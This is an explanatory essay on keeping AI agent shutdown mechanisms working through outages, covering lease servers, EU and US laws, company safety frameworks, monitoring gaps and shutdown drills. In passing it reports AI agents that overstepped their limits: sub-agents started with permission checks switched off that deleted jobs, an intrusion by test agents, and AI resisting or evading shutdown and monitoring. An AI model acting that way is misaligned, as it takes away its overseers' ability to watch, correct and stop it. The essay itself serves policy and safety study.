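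Requiring several parties to cooperate makes theft harder and outages more likely. Suppose three lease servers are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently.

| Servers needed for a renewal | Time a year when renewal is impossible | Servers that must refuse to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.03 seconds | All three |
| Any two | About 1.6 minutes | Two |
| All three | About 26 hours | One |

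If any one server can renew the lease, the agent hardly ever stops needlessly, but a single server that missed the stop order can keep it running. Requiring two of the three looks like the best compromise. But with a β of 10%, failures with a shared cause would raise both of the shorter times to nearly an hour, so the servers should differ in location, software and update schedule. Only interruptions longer than the lease stop the agent, so it will stop needlessly less often if most interruptions are brief.

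Power cuts are a particular problem for chips because a security block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so a data centre can't restart until it has reached the authoriser. Petrie's example has a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, or about 23,000 licences a second. Even if the authoriser could issue another 23,000 a second in emergencies, a site with 100,000 chips would need 72 minutes to get its first full set. After a regional blackout, many sites would be requesting licences at once over damaged networks. AWS's lease renewals became congested in this way in October 2025.

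A mass expiry could strain the electricity grid, as the sudden disconnections in Virginia did, if it idled a large share of the chips in one area. Staggering expiry times across groups of chips would spread out the stoppage. It would also warn operators of a fault in the authoriser, because a few machines would stop before the rest.

The best reply to the objection is that a failed stop command is worse than a failed lease server. When a lease server fails, the agents stop and people notice within minutes, but when an ordinary stop command fails, the agent keeps running, perhaps unnoticed. For the retailer's clean-up job, avoiding that is worth a few needless stops a year. It may not be for a hospital or a power station, where the lease should remove only the powers that people can do without.

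## Legal duties, company commitments and tests

The retailer chose its leases, database gateway and printed procedures itself, and few laws would have required any of them. Several laws and bills call for a way to stop an AI system, but they don't necessarily require it to work during an outage.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that removes duplicate accounts probably wouldn't count. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies that use them must keep any logs that are under their control. Neither duty requires a copy at another site, which would protect the log from a fire.

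Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. As Perez points out, the Act doesn't define a safe state. It also doesn't require the button to work without a network or a cloud control plane, so the kind of stop command that got stuck at AWS in October 2025 would probably satisfy Article 14.

Article 15, on robustness, comes closest to covering outages. Under it, suppliers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans, so they can choose another method instead.

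None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Once the duties apply, a company that has reason to think its high-risk system is dangerous must suspend it and inform first the supplier, then the authorities. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which the parties must be told but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. That confirmation is the hard part during an outage, because a command that was accepted may not have reached the machine.

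The duty to act can also fall on a company that doesn't run the model's servers. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, takes over the supplier's duties. The original supplier, which may still run the servers, must help the new supplier certify the system but doesn't have to help stop it.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A monitor losing power probably wouldn't qualify by itself. The law also doesn't authorize the state to stop the model.

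Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and every modified version under their control. The word "promptly" might have covered outages, because a developer that had to wait five hours for a control plane to recover could not shut down a model promptly.

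The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to maintain the ability to stop the system from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, such as an AI sabotaging an order to shut it down, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company would have to confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would have to verify this.

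The confirmation is an improvement on the EU's rules, but the bill contains nothing about outages, tests or drills. It also excuses any technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair to a company that looks for faults and repairs them, but a company that never tested its switch could have a broken one for years and face no penalty if it fixed it within 30 days of noticing. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, which could recommend regular tests.

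Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with a Republican colleague on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that intrusion, which began inside a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ended.

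Other bills are less specific. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the US standards institute would write guidelines for controlling agents. The original version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties, but one of its sponsors now wants to keep the stronger state laws.

### Seven of forty instruments

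Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding duties or powers to stop something in only seven.

| Instrument | Who stops the AI or orders the stop | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company using the system, or its human overseer; the European Commission can have a model withdrawn | The running system, or its sale |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can request it, to prevent imminent harm to people | The running system |
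| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and suppliers after a serious incident, or a government agency | The running system, or its sale |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister, after finding a violation | A service |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Suppliers for illegal content, or regulators | A service |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Suppliers facing a major security threat, or regulators | A service |
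| California's AI Transparency Act | The supplier, within 96 hours of learning that a customer has disabled the labelling of AI content | That customer's use |

Perez found six places where somebody can halt an agent. Three of these are the servers a deployment runs on, the chips and the power supply, and no instrument in force covers any of the three. An official who wanted to halt an agent at one of them during an outage would have to rely on some other law.

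The count leaves out rules for existing activities that now use AI. For example, the EU requires a kill function in algorithmic trading, so a bank may have firmer duties than the table shows, while the retailer has no such rule to follow.

### What stopped AI systems in practice

Perez also examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and set aside 187 in which AI was only incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (about 80%), nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff built into the system. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76, government orders for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34.

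Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident independently under fixed instructions. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop would have been feasible in about 60%. Much of the 80% could be due to chance, because most incidents have the same answer. The agreement score corrected for chance is 0.46, where 1 is perfect, which implies that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. Perez settled the disagreements by a set procedure, then rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were hard, and changed the coding of five.

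The main finding does not measure how often stops fail. An incident counts as having no stop if the harm was over before anyone could act, as in a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. A stop that quietly prevented harm would rarely appear in the database. The results also don't separate out stops that an outage had disabled, so they can't show how often that happens.

They are more informative about what was missing. In 632 of the 972 incidents, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. In 506 of those the gap was legal, because nobody had the authority to require a stop. That count depends partly on Perez's decision to classify most deepfakes as legal gaps. Among systems that acted with little supervision, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents like the retailer's, so this is limited evidence about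 such agents.

In the other 340 incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it. Perez gives an example from outside AI, in which a law requiring a working stop button wouldn't have helped. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

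### What companies have promised

Companies could go further than the law in their own safety frameworks, but Perez concludes that no leading developer's framework treats the ability to interrupt a model as a design commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) supports this. Where an AI might carry out sabotage, the policy recommends restricting what it can access, reviewing its code, monitoring it, and testing its abilities and inclinations, but doesn't list a way to stop it while it is running.

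The policy is more ambitious about monitoring. Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems. Its safety roadmap describes such plans in more detail, but the company calls the roadmap's contents public goals, not hard commitments. Central logs are easier to search, but if they are all kept in one store, an outage there could cut off every monitor that reads them. The plan doesn't include a fallback for that case.

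An earlier risk report from Anthropic lists a wider mix of monitoring methods, including automatic review of its programming agent's work, checks on proposed code changes, and staff noticing problems during their own work. Relying on staff to notice problems is unsystematic, but it doesn't require a log store.

Monitoring still had gaps in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes an agent that followed outdated instructions and started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. Monitoring didn't cover the sub-agents, and one of them deleted many computing jobs, which is how staff learned of the problem. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

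The sub-agents ran unsupervised even though there was no outage. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented them from skipping their checks, but its after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. The company's report covers events only up to 15 July, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so coverage may have improved since. In another risk report, Anthropic says it hopes to improve coverage but doesn't promise to do so by a set date.

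According to Perez, when Google DeepMind assesses a model's risk under its framework, it considers the chance that the model's safeguards will be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". An outage that takes down a filter arguably deactivates it. But the company makes this assessment before release, and if the remaining risk is too high, its only response is to withhold the model. The framework has no procedure for a model that is already running.

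In its framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" risk level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model called Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. The framework relies on containers and restricted permissions to guard against a misaligned model. These could help in an outage because they work without anyone sending a command.

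Microsoft's 2022 *Responsible AI Standard* requires developers to describe how they would undo a release or turn off a feature, and how long each would take to reach every endpoint. For an outage plan, they would need to answer again, assuming the control plane is down.

Perez's conclusion therefore seems right about the frameworks, but it doesn't show that developers can't stop their models. Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026, and the EU's voluntary code of practice commits signatories to withdraw or recall a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. The frameworks don't promise that these stops would work during an outage, so customers have less reason to assume they would.

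### Testing a stop that people rarely use

A rarely used shutdown mechanism can break without anyone noticing, for example when a credential expires, someone renames a server, or an update changes a command. The fault does no harm until someone needs the mechanism, so the operator has to check for it.

Suppose such a fault arises once in ten years on average, and a full test always finds it. The fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The share of time when the stop doesn't work is then about

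failure rate × test interval ÷ 2.

With yearly tests, this is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%, which is about 18 days a year. With monthly tests, it is about 0.4%, or about a day and a half a year. If nobody ever tests the stop, the chance that it is broken reaches 63% after ten years.

More frequent tests aren't always better, since the stop may be unavailable during a test. The table assumes that a full test disables the stop for an hour. It also includes a quick test, which takes no time but finds only 80% of faults.

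| Schedule | Hours a year lost to hidden faults | Hours a year lost to tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every year | 438 | 1 | 439 |
| Full test every month | 37 | 12 | 49 |
| Full test every week | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Quick test every month, full test every five years | 467 | Under 1 | About 467 |

The last schedule has far more tests than the first but is slightly worse, because faults the quick test misses can stay hidden for up to five years. AWS's "dry run" option is this kind of quick test, because it checks only whether the operator has permission.

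These figures cover only faults that a test on an ordinary day would reveal. A stop command that needs the cloud's control plane could pass every monthly test for ten years and then fail in the first control plane outage. To find that weakness, the retailer has to test the stop with the control plane unavailable.

### Breaking things on purpose

Cloud companies have long run this kind of test. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Google runs company-wide exercises in which staff pretend a disaster has taken out an office or a data centre. In a typical exercise, engineers predict how the system will respond, break a small part of it, compare the result with the prediction, and undo the damage if customers start to notice.

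The retailer could do the same with a test agent that deletes one dummy account a second. Engineers would block the connection between the agent's machine and the control plane, disable the normal sign-in for participants, and then ask someone to stop the agent. They should measure the time from that request to the last deletion in the database, because a status page may show "stopping" long before the agent stops. They should then restore the connections and watch for an hour in case the agent or one of its sub-agents starts again.

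Two public cases each cover part of a test of stopping an AI during an outage. Cloudflare's emergency-access drill in April 2026 didn't involve stopping an AI. Anthropic really did stop its models when it withdrew them in June, but its networks were presumably working. Developers may well run tests that combine the two without publishing them. If so, customers can't tell which developers have practised.

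*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommended regular exercises. It also found that companies' frameworks had no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. An exercise would expose this problem quickly, because a participant would have to decide whether to order a response.

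### The case against stricter duties

If a law required every shutdown mechanism to work during an outage, companies would have to pay for separate networks, emergency accounts and staff to maintain them. Regular drills would be a small expense for a firm that earns $500 million a year from one model, but TechTarget notes that few companies would reach that threshold. For a small retailer, the full set of backups could cost more than its AI agent saves. Some companies already write kill-switch terms into their contracts with AI suppliers, which lets them pay for only the protection they need.

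Stricter duties would also cause more needless stops. McEachran warns that a mandatory shutdown could disrupt work around the world, and both SB 1047 and the Kill Switch Act call for weighing the risk to critical infrastructure. To limit this harm, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests handling accidents with automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly, like those that halt stock market trading. For an AI that deliberately resists control, he proposes increasingly severe steps, each requiring human authorisation. An ordinary outage is an accident, so a short automatic pause suits it better than a government order.

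The most severe steps in Gruetzemacher's plan include shutting down power grids, which could endanger people on life support. He argues that officials will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if hospitals and food suppliers can cope with it. If so, spending on helping hospitals work without their AI may do as much to make a shutdown feasible as spending on the shutdown mechanism itself.

Security is a harder objection to answer because, as Perez acknowledges, every party that can stop an AI is another party an attacker can impersonate. The system therefore has to check who sent a stop command and whether they had the authority. A duty to make the stop work during an outage complicates this check, since the identity provider may be down. The company could issue signing keys in advance and let the gateway verify them offline, but it would then have trouble cancelling a stolen key. If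 the keys can only stop the agent, a thief could cause an expensive interruption but couldn't take control of it. That risk is probably acceptable for most companies, though not for a hospital.

Governments could also misuse shutdown orders. The US government disclosed no specific national-security finding when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the order would not expire. Perez proposes that each order state its reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show a fresh need for it, and set the conditions for restarting.

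Perez also proposes delaying the point at which an action becomes irreversible, which avoids many of these problems. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and the retailer's database could keep deleted accounts recoverable for 30 days. If an outage then disabled every stop for a day, the agent could delete 86,400 accounts and the retailer could restore them all. However, customers who asked the retailer to erase their data would have to wait, and the delay is no use for actions that must happen immediately, such as steering a car.
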